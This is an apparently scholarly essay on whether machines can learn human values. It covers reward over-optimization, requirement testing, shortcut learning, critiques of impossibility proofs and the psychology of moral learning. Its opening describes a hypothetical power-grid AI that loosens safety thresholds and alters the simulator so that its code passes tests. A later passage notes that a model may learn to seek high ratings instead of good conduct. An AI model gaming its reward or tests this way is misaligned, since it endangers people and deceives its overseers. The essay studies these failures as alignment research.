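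A very capable system could produce much worse results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A system that acted at random would be unlikely to get a code change accepted.

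Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its learned reward contains an enormous amount of information about the true one. In their model, nearly all the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are bad, and any particular outcome is seldom attainable. They also assume, unrealistically, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns people dislike one blackout learns nothing about whether they dislike another. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same reward and argue that the difficulty remains, but leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

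Limiting the optimization recovers some value. In the same model, the agent can be penalized for departing from a default behaviour that needs no knowledge of the world. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some learned reward and some degree of optimization together beat the default. The only condition is that some of the equally good defaults sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't establish how much optimization is right in practice.

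*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how that degree depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues needed a true reward they could observe, so they used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on its choices in 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 candidate answers to each new prompt, and recorded the highest true reward it reached at any number of candidates.

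This peak rose very slowly, in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve of that shape explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it was slow. The growth stayed slow when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

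The theory behind this curve treats the answers' true rewards as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. Since the best of n such draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average, the gain can be at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)),

even if every answer suits every prompt. For 600 comparisons this ceiling is 3.8σ, and for 300,000 it is 5.2σ. So 500 times as much data raises it by 37%, and doubling it from 3.8σ would take about a trillion comparisons.

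The amount of data also limits how hard a model should be optimized. Aouad and colleagues measure optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the base model, and conclude that it should grow only like ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, which picks the best of N candidates, the divergence is about ln N − 1, so N should grow at most roughly in proportion to M. They have not yet tested this with human judges or with models trained by reinforcement learning.

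*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows models through training. The models' rewards came from language models that wrote out verdicts, some after reasoning. A separate reward model served as the standard, and the trained models' scores on it rose early in training and fell later. Reports that give only the best point in each run hide this decline.

### Testing many requirements

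Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to replace the single average with a large collection of requirements, an approach they call Aligned-PAC learning. Each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The goal is to find a system h that minimizes

the probability, for a requirement drawn from T, that the average of ℓ(h, x) over D exceeds τ.

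For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another might limit the share of hazardous scenes that end in a collision. Reducing the imitation loss below its limit then can't make up for too many collisions. Developers can also give hazards a large weight in T, even if they are rare on the road.

Alignment then becomes a question of generalization. Developers train the system on some requirements and check whether it also meets new ones from T. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a score, the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds its threshold, or zero if it doesn't. Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. They then estimate the gap between the average score over all of T and the average over the training requirements. To get within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough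 to test

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² new requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each,

rounding both numbers up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 new requirements with 10 examples each. The developer also has to make as many tests on the training requirements, which brings the total to 70,120 examples.

An ε of 0.1 allows an average squared excess of 0.1, which could mean that 10% of the requirements fail as badly as possible, or that the system exceeds every threshold by about 0.32. Reducing ε to 0.01 with the same method takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua found a sampling method that needs far fewer examples, but they prove that in general the number of new requirements must still grow like 1/ε².

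A pass-or-fail test needs fewer examples. Suppose a developer tests the system on 600 new requirements with 35 examples each, 21,000 in all, and accepts it only if it passes on every requirement. If the system's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of the requirements in T, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good system may fail this test by chance if its losses are close to the thresholds.

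The tolerated 1% is again an average, this time over requirements, and it could include the one about medical emergencies. Once someone has thought of that requirement, the developer can reduce the risk by giving the requirement more weight, which is an advantage over an average that depends on how often emergencies happen.

Meeting all the training requirements at once can also take many rounds of training. The proposed method repeatedly trains a model and then increases the weight of the requirements that model violates. The final system picks one of these models at random each time. The proof assumes that some single model meets every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training comes close enough to the best result for its weights. With 1,000 requirements, a remaining margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives about 32,000 rounds as sufficient, though fewer may be enough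 in practice.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before it will meet unseen ones. They also don't say how to build T so that it represents what people intend, and every guarantee depends on that. For example, thousands of near-duplicate requirements could still miss something important. They suggest that an AI system might write the requirements, but it could miss the same things as the system under test. For human values, this is the old problem of specifying what people want, except that people can state it piece by piece.

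### Simpler solutions that are slightly wrong

Training may settle on a wrong solution even if the intended one fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, base this argument on a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs solutions by how well they fit and how simple they are. With n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

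nL + λ ln n,

where L is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the more accurate solution wins. Until then, the learner may prefer a simpler and less accurate one.

Take the rule that causing pain is wrong unless the other person consented. A shortcut might treat every "yes" as consent, even one given under threat. Suppose such threats occur in one example in 1,000, the shortcut's loss is one unit higher on each of those examples, and the correct rule's λ is higher by 100. The learner will then choose the shortcut until it has seen about 1.4 million examples. If threats occur in one example in 100,000, it will need about 190 million. Rare mistakes are hard to notice and hard to correct because they barely change the average loss.

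Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values are especially prone to this because they involve so many exceptions and fine distinctions. A rule of thumb that works on most training examples may be much simpler than the values themselves. They add that shrinking models to run on phones and robots may make the problem worse, because the methods developers use give up some accuracy for simplicity.

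The theory describes Bayesian learners, and gradient descent may not behave the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did. Small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalized, while the complex one memorized the training data. A preference for simplicity also seems to have helped the network that learned to add numbers on a circle. So this preference is harmful only when the shortcut is simpler than what people meant. A model that learned a concept of coercion in pretraining may need little extra complexity to apply it to consent.

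### Knowing when to ask

A learner doesn't have to be right about everything if it can tell when it might be wrong. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep updating its reward function and ask its designer about outcomes it is uncertain about. The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues is similarly cautious, but it stays close to what the base model would have done instead of asking anyone.

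Referring the cases a system is least sure about to a person could remove most of the errors with modest human effort. Suppose the system that makes 10,000 errors in a million requests refers its 20,000 least certain cases. If those include 9,000 of the errors, and the person answers them correctly, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

A system that asks when it is unsure still makes errors when it is confident, and a search for high scores will find them. If the system confidently gives one answer in 1,000 an inflated score that beats all the others, picking the best of 1,000 candidates returns such an answer 63% of the time. The system therefore also needs a limit on how hard it optimizes.

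Shortcuts make it harder for a learner to detect when it should ask. A learner that has settled on "every yes is consent" has no basis for flagging a "yes" given under threat as uncertain. If it had also kept the rule "only a freely given yes is consent", the two rules would give different answers in this case, and it could ask. So the reply works best for learners that keep track of several explanations of their data instead of settling on one.

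Asking also takes time, and the system needs something safe to do in the meantime. A car can't consult its passengers just before a collision, but it can brake. In Marklund and colleagues' model, simple default behaviour is always reasonably safe. But in a medical emergency, waiting for an answer may be as harmful as giving the wrong one.

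## Attempts to prove that human values are too hard to learn

The difficulties described so far depend on what the target is and what the learner sees. Some researchers have argued for a stronger claim, that no feasible method could learn human behaviour or human values.

The most detailed argument comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof that nobody can feasibly train a system on human data to behave like a human being. People's choices and moral judgements are behaviour too, so if the proof applies to people, it threatens most attempts to learn values from data.

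### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues named their theorem after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample error-free data that pair a situation with a human behaviour, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all such behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

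the probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia may also fail most of the time, if the chance of success meets the same condition. The researchers call this problem AI-by-Learning. They made the requirements weak on purpose, because if even this is infeasible, building a convincingly human-like system should be harder still.

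Their proof starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a number k and samples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. The task is to tell which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x, or no program of at most k bits predicts y noticeably better than a coin flip. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Hirahara that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are extreme opposites. A fast method for solving it would therefore give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

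A fast learner for AI-by-Learning would provide such a method. The method treats x as the situation and y as the behaviour, trains the learner on the samples, and tests the resulting program on new ones. The learner can beat chance only if a perfect program exists, and in that case it should sometimes do so. Suppose that one training run in 100 succeeds and that a successful run gives 60% accuracy. Then 459 runs have a 99% chance of including a success, and 2,000 new samples per run are enough to distinguish a real success from a lucky one. The learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out unless every NP problem has a fast randomized method.

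Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of time or data. They extend this conclusion to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people test them too leniently.

### Human behaviour is one distribution among many

The proof fails at the step that treats x as a situation and y as a human behaviour. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that fits the promise, so the argument rules out only a learner that succeeds on all of them, whereas Ingenia needs one that succeeds on human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that van Rooij and colleagues have proved that some functions cannot be learned even though it is easy to generate samples of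 them. This does not show that human behaviour cannot be learned. Similarly, nobody knows a fast way to factor every large number, but 10³⁰⁰ is easy to factor into twos and fives.

The same proof would rule out image recognition. If photographs replace the situations and the names of objects replace the behaviours, every step still holds. It would follow that no feasible learner could name the objects in photographs even slightly better than chance, but machines plainly can. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research on how differently networks and people see, and they might reply that image recognition isn't truly human-like. But their theorem rules out doing even slightly better than chance, and a classifier that mistakes some dogs for wolves still does far better than that.

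They also write that systems trained on human data will be wrong in exponentially many situations. This may be true but not matter much. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so a system that gets 99% of them right is still wrong in about 10²⁸.

Ingenia's formal task is trivial for ordinary conversation. Suppose the behaviours are replies of 20 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ such strings. Even if a person might give any of a trillion different replies, a random string would match one of them only about once in 4 × 10¹⁶ attempts. People sometimes answer almost any question with "I have no idea", so a program that always gives that reply beats chance by an enormous margin without having learned anything. The difficulty in the theorem must therefore come from distributions quite unlike human conversation.

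The limit on the program's length also matters. When Perfect-vs-Chance has no perfect program, the promise is only that programs of at most k bits do no better than chance. A longer program might do better, so a learner allowed to return longer programs could not be used to tell the two cases apart. Kearns and Valiant's results on formulas and automata have no such limit, but they require the stronger assumption that a particular cryptographic problem is hard.

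Van Rooij and colleagues have a better case against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that supporting this claim requires a procedure that provably finds a human-like system in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has such a procedure, and the flaw in their proof doesn't change that.

They do not seem to have answered the objection about distributions. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article that relies on the theorem, repeats its conclusion and adds that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. The article does not discuss whether human behaviour resembles the distributions in the proof.

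### Three obstacles to repairing the proof

Guerzhoy, who has published a separate reply to the proof in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, doubts that it can easily be repaired. One obstacle is that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like". Requiring only a reply that some person might give is too weak, because a program that always says "I have no idea" would qualify. Guerzhoy mentions a stricter definition, under which people, including experts, cannot distinguish the system's language from a human being's in any context, but he adds that some sceptics would reject this too. The definition also describes a test for a finished system, whereas a proof must specify which distributions of behaviour are human.

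A second obstacle is the learner's inductive bias. A network that learns simple patterns first might fail on the distributions in the proof but do well on human behaviour. To show that it must fail on human behaviour, someone would have to analyse its bias and prove that it is poorly suited to learning that behaviour. Such analysis is difficult even for toy targets. For example, the estimate that ordinary networks need about 10 billion steps to learn rule B is still a conjecture.

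Someone could instead try to prove that only a subset of human behaviour is infeasible to learn. Encryption provides an example of such a subset. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute any computable function, so a woman could encrypt today's date with a secret key, and no feasible learner could predict what she would write. But a system that failed only at predicting ciphers could still understand her in every other way. A useful proof would have to define a subset that is both infeasible to learn and important, which is about as hard as defining "human-like".

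Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the usual assumption that P does not equal NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

This argument has weaknesses too. Evolution did not learn from a record of human behaviour, so its success does not show that a learner could learn from one. Evolution also took billions of years to produce brains of a limited size, while intractability concerns how quickly the difficulty grows with size. Succeeding at one size is compatible with very fast growth. But for the same reason, a theorem about growth alone cannot show that human behaviour is already too complex to learn.

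### Values that contradict one another

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and raises the learnability of values as part of that case. He observes that computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done so for the control of AI. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who says "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof rules something out or only that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first.

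On learning values, he only suggests, without proof, that because human values contradict one another, "it is possible that they would be unlearnable" by any efficient method.

Contradictions do not by themselves make a target unlearnable. Suppose a man gives the opposite of his usual verdict at random one time in ten. A learner then cannot predict more than 90% of his verdicts, but it may still be able to learn his usual ones, though it will need more examples. Whether it also needs much more computing depends on the rule behind the verdicts. Random mistakes make a parity of many features extremely hard to learn, but they make an additive rule like rule A only slightly harder.

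A person's principles can also conflict without making his verdicts inconsistent. When a friend asks what he thought of her singing, the honest answer may differ from the kind one. But he may always decide such cases the same way, and the learner only has to predict his decisions. If he cannot decide, the options may be incommensurable, like those facing Sartre's student, and then more computing power would not help the learner.

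Yampolskiy argues for a very strict standard of safety. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, and writes that for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety". PAC learning cannot meet that standard even for a task like recognizing cats, because it always allows some error and some chance of failure. The standard may be a good reason not to rely on learning alone when the stakes are this high, but it does not make human values harder to learn than other targets.

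### Hard moral problems and ordinary verdicts

One might also expect values to be hard to learn because moral problems are hard to solve. Stenseke found that most problems posed by the major ethical theories are intractable in the worst case, and attributes this to factors such as the number of possible combinations of actions, uncertainty about their effects, and the need to anticipate how other people will respond.

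If a charity can fund any combination of 100 projects whose benefits depend on one another, a utilitarian looking for the best combination has about 10³⁰ to choose from. Rule-based ethics has hard problems too. Someone might have a long list of conditional duties, such as "if you lend the car to your sister, either tell your brother or pay for his taxi". Deciding whether that person can fulfil all of them at once is a version of the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

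In both cases the theory is already known, and the hard part is working out what it requires. The charity's goal, to do as much good as possible, takes one sentence to state. If people compared small plans with known benefits, a learner could infer how much weight they gave each kind of benefit, even though finding the best of all possible plans would remain infeasible. Rule C, by contrast, is easy to compute with the key but infeasible to learn. So how hard a moral problem is to solve is little evidence of how hard it is to learn what people think about it.

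Stenseke himself proposes that human moral thinking has to be tractable, and that people therefore rely on methods that do not always find the ideal answer. A donor might choose the ten projects that look best individually and ignore how they interact. To predict her choice, a learner has to learn this shortcut, which is much simpler than finding the best combination of projects.

People could not provide examples of the hardest cases anyway. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) shows that, under a standard assumption, any fast process that generates examples of an NP-hard yes-or-no task with correct answers produces examples of an easier task instead. Anyone can check an answer by running the process again with the same random choices, so every example comes with a short proof of its answer, whether yes or no. Under the assumption, an NP-hard task also has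 cases without such proofs, and the process can never generate these with their answers. Solving some hard cases slowly and then quickly producing variations on them does not remove the problem.

This matters if the target is what an ideal utilitarian would do, because a model could do well on every example people could provide and still fail on cases too hard for them to work out. It matters much less if the target is people's own verdicts, because whatever people say is then the correct label.

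### Agreement among many people

Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) is about communication rather than computing time. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree on M objectives. Each agent starts with its own information and its own estimate of how well an objective is met. The agents exchange messages until their estimates are within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, a hospital's staff and its AI system might have to agree on how well a treatment plan serves a patient's comfort, privacy and chances of recovery.

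Nayebi proved that in some cases the number of bits agents must exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives, and that it also grows with the number of agents. Unlimited computing power does not help, because the agents still have to tell each other what they know. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a smaller set of objectives or decide which ones matter most.

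Here "all human values" means a very long list of objectives, each requiring separate agreement. The proof works only if agreeing on one objective does not settle the others, but real values overlap much more than that. Someone who knows that a patient hates strangers seeing her undressed can guess how she would feel about a stranger reading her diary. If a few thousand shared considerations account for most of a million apparent values, the relevant M is closer to a few thousand.

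Growth in proportion to M is also much slower than the growth that makes ciphers secure. If each objective required 1,000 bits of communication, a million objectives would require a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. The number of agents is a more serious obstacle, since getting everyone alive to agree would be impractical. But an AI system can learn what people want without getting them to agree. The method of Barreto and colleagues, for example, can represent disagreements among people. Someone would still have to decide what the system should do when people disagree, and Nayebi's advice to set priorities is sensible for that decision.

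*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) describes an "alignment trilemma" for training on human feedback. According to the paper, no such system can both represent the values of a diverse population closely and remain reliable under attack and in new conditions with a feasible amount of data and computing. For a global population and strict levels of accuracy, the paper gives a lower bound on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

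For d = 100, that is about 10³⁰ operations. But 2^d is also the number of contexts that d yes-or-no features can describe, and a learner needs to consider each context separately only if the answers in some contexts carry no information about the answers in others. Rule A also covers 2¹⁰⁰ possible acts, yet a learner can find its weights from a manageable number of examples because the same weights apply to every act. Applying the trilemma to human values would require showing that they lack this kind of regularity.

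The paper is more useful for its practical estimate that representing the world's population would take 10 million to 100 million samples, while developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 from fairly similar people. This gap is a good reason to ask more people, and more varied ones, and a large company could afford to close it.

### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof would need a mathematical description of the human target, whether that is people's choices, their verdicts or their judgments after reflection. It would also need to specify which cases the learner will face, how much error is acceptable, and what information the learner receives, since a proof about learning from verdicts alone would not cover a learner that also receives people's reasons or asks them questions. Guerzhoy finds that even the sceptical arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proof, usually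 because cognitive science is not developed enough or because a worst-case result does not cover the average case.

The description would also have to cover a family of possible value systems, because no single function is unlearnable by every program. For any one function, some program already has it built in and needs no data, though we may have no idea how to write that program. Hardness proofs avoid this problem by making the target one of many possible functions, just as rule C's key is one of 2¹²⁸ possible keys. For human values, the family could include every value system that a child might acquire in some possible society.

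The proof also needs a reduction from a hard problem to this family. If the hard problem is finding the relevant features of a noisy parity, the proof would have to turn each instance into a collection of acts and some possible person's verdicts on them, so that anyone who could predict her verdicts on new acts could also solve the original problem. The acts would also have to occur about as often as they do in life, because even rule B becomes easy to learn when its features are rare. Van Rooij and colleagues have a reduction, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting distributions could come from a human being.

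Finally, the proof would have to give numbers. A theorem may show that learning time grows exponentially with the size of the target without showing that it is already too long for human values. Cryptographers deal with this by estimating how much computation the best known attack on a particular key length would take. A comparable estimate for values would have to give the number of steps needed to learn what one person, or one society, cares about.

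The reduction is probably the hardest part of such a proof, because it would have to encode a hard learning problem in the values of people who are still recognizably human. If someone's moral judgments encoded a noisy parity problem, her friends would find her about as baffling as the woman who judged by rule C.

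## What follows from the fact that people learn values

The main argument that values are learnable is that nearly all children acquire them within about twenty years, from limited experience and with a brain of limited size. If a child can acquire values, the argument goes, learning them can't require an infeasible amount of data or computing.

The argument works well against the most sweeping claims of impossibility. If a moral sense took 2¹⁰⁰ examples to learn from scratch, nobody could have learned one. But a child may be born with much of what she seems to learn. If so, her success is weak evidence that a machine starting without it could learn values too.

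### How much of morality is inborn

Noam Chomsky argued that children's knowledge of grammar goes so far beyond the speech they hear that part of it must be inborn. Some researchers believe the same is true of morality. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke 1998) sets out an early version of this view. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) defend the thesis that all humans have a moral faculty, with which they judge actions by their causes and consequences. Mikhail's main argument is the "poverty of the stimulus". People's moral rules depend on fine distinctions, such as whether someone did harm or allowed it, and whether they intended the harm or merely foresaw it. Parents hardly ever explain these distinctions, so Mikhail concludes that children do not learn them from experience alone.

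In the terms of learning theory, Mikhail's child starts with a small hypothesis class and only has to use experience to select from it. A machine without the child's inborn restrictions would have to search a larger class.

In *Rational Rules*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols replies that general statistical reasoning can produce the same distinctions. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, uses dice to explain Nichols's central idea, the size principle. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number by now. A particular sequence of 12 such rolls has a probability of (1/6)¹² with a six-sided die and (1/10)¹² with a ten-sided one. If the two dice were equally likely at first, the six-sided one is now (10/6)¹² ≈ 460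 times as probable. The size principle is that when nested hypotheses all fit the data, the smallest is the most probable.

Suppose a girl's parents scold her and her brothers about toys on the stairs. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving toys that someone else put there. If the children did both equally often, and the parents scolded them for a random selection of violations, each scolding for putting a toy there would double the odds in favor of the narrow rule. Ten such scoldings, with none for leaving a toy, would multiply those odds by 1,024. So the girl could learn the distinction between doing and allowing without anyone mentioning it.

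This depends on how the parents choose what to mention. If only one in ten scoldings under the wider rule would be about leaving a toy, ten examples that aren't about that favour the narrow rule by only about 3 to 1, and it takes 44 such examples to reach 100 to 1.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed the size principle as an alternative to an innate moral grammar. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their work, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome. Participants extended the rule to acts that caused other outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome.

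However, Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people inferred from a single example that a rule covered only acts. In the case of the toys, one example would give odds of only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned an "overhypothesis", a belief about what rules are usually like. If nine in ten of the rules someone knows cover only acts, she starts with odds of 9 to 1, and one example raises them to 18 to 1, or about 95%. An inborn bias of the same strength would produce the same result, so this finding alone can't show whether the bias is learned or inborn.

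Nichols uses similar reasoning to explain other features of morality. A child who hears only about stealing from neighbours may infer that the rule protects only neighbours. If adults keep telling her what is forbidden, she can infer that whatever they don't mention is allowed.

May finds the account valuable but incomplete. Many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so children have to learn wide rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle can accommodate this, because a single scolding for leaving a toy on the stairs eliminates the narrow rule. Exceptions are harder to accommodate, since parents who forbid lying rarely list the lies they would excuse. May thinks children learn these partly by noticing that nobody punishes white lies and that such lies hardly hurt. This learning takes years, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,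 children seem to grow more willing to make exceptions from preschool age into later childhood, for instance by accepting that it is sometimes all right to share unequally.

People also revise the rules they were taught. May points out that American attitudes to gay people changed within a few decades in every age group. He thinks an important reason was that people who loved a gay daughter or friend noticed they could not consistently condemn other gay couples. A learner that had only counted the verdicts of earlier decades would have missed this change. It might have anticipated the change if it had also learned how people reason from one verdict to another.

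Whether people learn all their values or are born with some of them matters less for a machine than one might expect. The poverty of the stimulus concerns what a child hears. If an inborn faculty leads adults everywhere to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, their writing will contain a huge number of moral judgments that reflect this distinction, and a machine can learn it from those. This would fail only if the inborn part were too complicated to infer from the judgments it produces.

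### What evolution could have built in

Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, also proposed a model of how complicated an evolved mechanism can be. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism faces situations x described by n conditions, each either +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response to each situation, also +1 or −1, and the organism's genes produce a response r. The performance of r is

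the average of f(x)r(x) over the situations the organism meets,

which is 1 if every response is right and 0 if the responses are no better than coin flips. In each generation, a limited number of mutations compete, and a sample of experiences measures how well each performs. If some improve performance by more than a set tolerance, one of those takes over. If none do, a roughly neutral mutation takes over, which may mean no change. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with numbers of mutations, experiences and generations that grow only polynomially.

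The restriction is that selection responds only to the total score, unlike a PAC learner, which can examine the particular cases it got wrong. Kanade (2011) reports in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* that Vitaly Feldman proved Valiant's model equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and finds out roughly how well it correlates with the target.

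Parities such as rule B are not evolvable when the conditions are independent coin flips, because a nearly correct rule scores no better than chance. Valiant proved that rules of the form "respond only if all of these conditions hold" are evolvable in the same setting. Each mutation adds a condition, drops one or swaps one for another. With 100 conditions there are about 10,000 such mutations, and until the rule is right, at least one of them detectably improves it.

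Kanade also reports a more surprising limit. Linear separators, the class that contains rule A, are not evolvable even to slightly better than chance if the same process has to work for every distribution of situations. Ordinary statistical queries can learn this class. To see the difference, note that any query Φ about a situation x and its correct response y (+1 or −1) splits into two parts,

Φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x).

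The average of a(x) depends only on how common different situations are, and the average of y·b(x) is a correlation with the target. So correlational queries lack only information about how common situations are. That lack matters less in a stable environment, because the process of mutation could already be adapted to it.

If the model is roughly right, a single stage of evolution could have given people motives that each helped a little, such as a dislike of pain or an attachment to their children, but not a motive that was useful only when six features combined in the right way. Valiant also proves that everything evolvable in this sense is efficiently learnable from examples. But the examples in that theorem are labeled with the best response for the organism, whereas a machine that is learning human values sees what people do and say.

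Valiant thinks evolution mostly proceeds in layers, each using the products of the one before. Mechanisms of any complexity can arise this way as long as each layer is useful by itself. Learnability is then guaranteed for each layer separately. A learner that saw only the final behaviour might still be unable to work out the layers, just as a chain of easy steps can be infeasible to learn from its outcome alone.

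The model greatly simplifies evolution by assuming a fixed ideal function during each stage and letting only one genome survive per generation. Valiant's proof for the "all of these conditions" rules also uses on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences to test each mutation. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁸, far more than a band of early humans could have had. Fewer may be enough, since the proof shows only that this number is sufficient. Valiant leaves open whether real evolution is more powerful than the model, but conjectures that anything evolution can produce is still PAC learnable.

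### A small inborn part that may matter a lot

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Quintin Pope both think evolution supplied only a modest part of human values directly, but they draw different lessons for AI. Wentworth guesses that people learn their values from fewer than 1,000 inborn elements, and probably fewer than 100, each about as complex as a crude face detector. If each element took 10,000 bits to describe, 1,000 of them would take 10 million bits, less than 0.2% of the estimate based on the genome. The finite-class formula then gives about 690 million examples, assuming clean labels and ε = 0.01.

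Wentworth still thinks those elements are essential, and that finding a reliable training signal is harder than handling their complexity. Almost any demanding long-term goal rewards competence, but few training signals teach good values. For example, if people rate an AI system's answers, "get high ratings" may be at least as simple to learn as "do what is good", and it fits the ratings better wherever the raters make mistakes.

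Pope puts more weight on what happens during a person's life. In his view, a lifetime's experiences are the training data, and each generation of evolution only slightly adjusts the system that labels them as good or bad. People seek out ice cream because eating it activated their reward circuits, not because they have a gene for it. Without that reward, they would not have acquired the taste. Pope infers that developers can prevent bad values in AI systems by not rewarding bad actions, though he admits this isn't easy when they use learned rewards whose exact shape they don't know. Critics reply that this amounts to telling developers to use the correct reward function.

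Neither researcher has measured the size of the inborn part, but even a small one could determine much of what people care about. A boy who felt nothing at other people's distress might learn every rule his sister did and predict her moral judgments perfectly, yet not care about the rules. Learning like his might satisfy someone who only wants a machine to know human values, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the machine to act on them.

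### Whether moral concepts follow a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a more general argument for learnability that doesn't depend on how much is inborn. People learn words such as "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, nobody could learn from those cases how to apply the word to new ones. So moral concepts must follow some pattern, even if nobody can state it. The no-free-lunch theorem implies something similar about learners in general.

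Their essay *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, illustrates how verdicts depend on the facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to the original verdict. Each new fact flips the verdict, as in a parity, but addition explains these flips. If the broken promise counts for −1, the life saved for +5 and the other deaths for −50, the running totals are −1, 4 and −46.

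Particularists deny that morality depends on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a feature that counts in favour of one action can count against another. For example, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life.

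If reasons can reverse like this, it is unclear what anyone learns from past cases. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, notes that when a feature matters in an imagined case, particularists cannot infer that it must matter in the same way elsewhere. Dancy answers that an experienced judge knows a range of contributions a feature can make, much as an English speaker knows the uses of "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four" even though "and" does not join two statements there.

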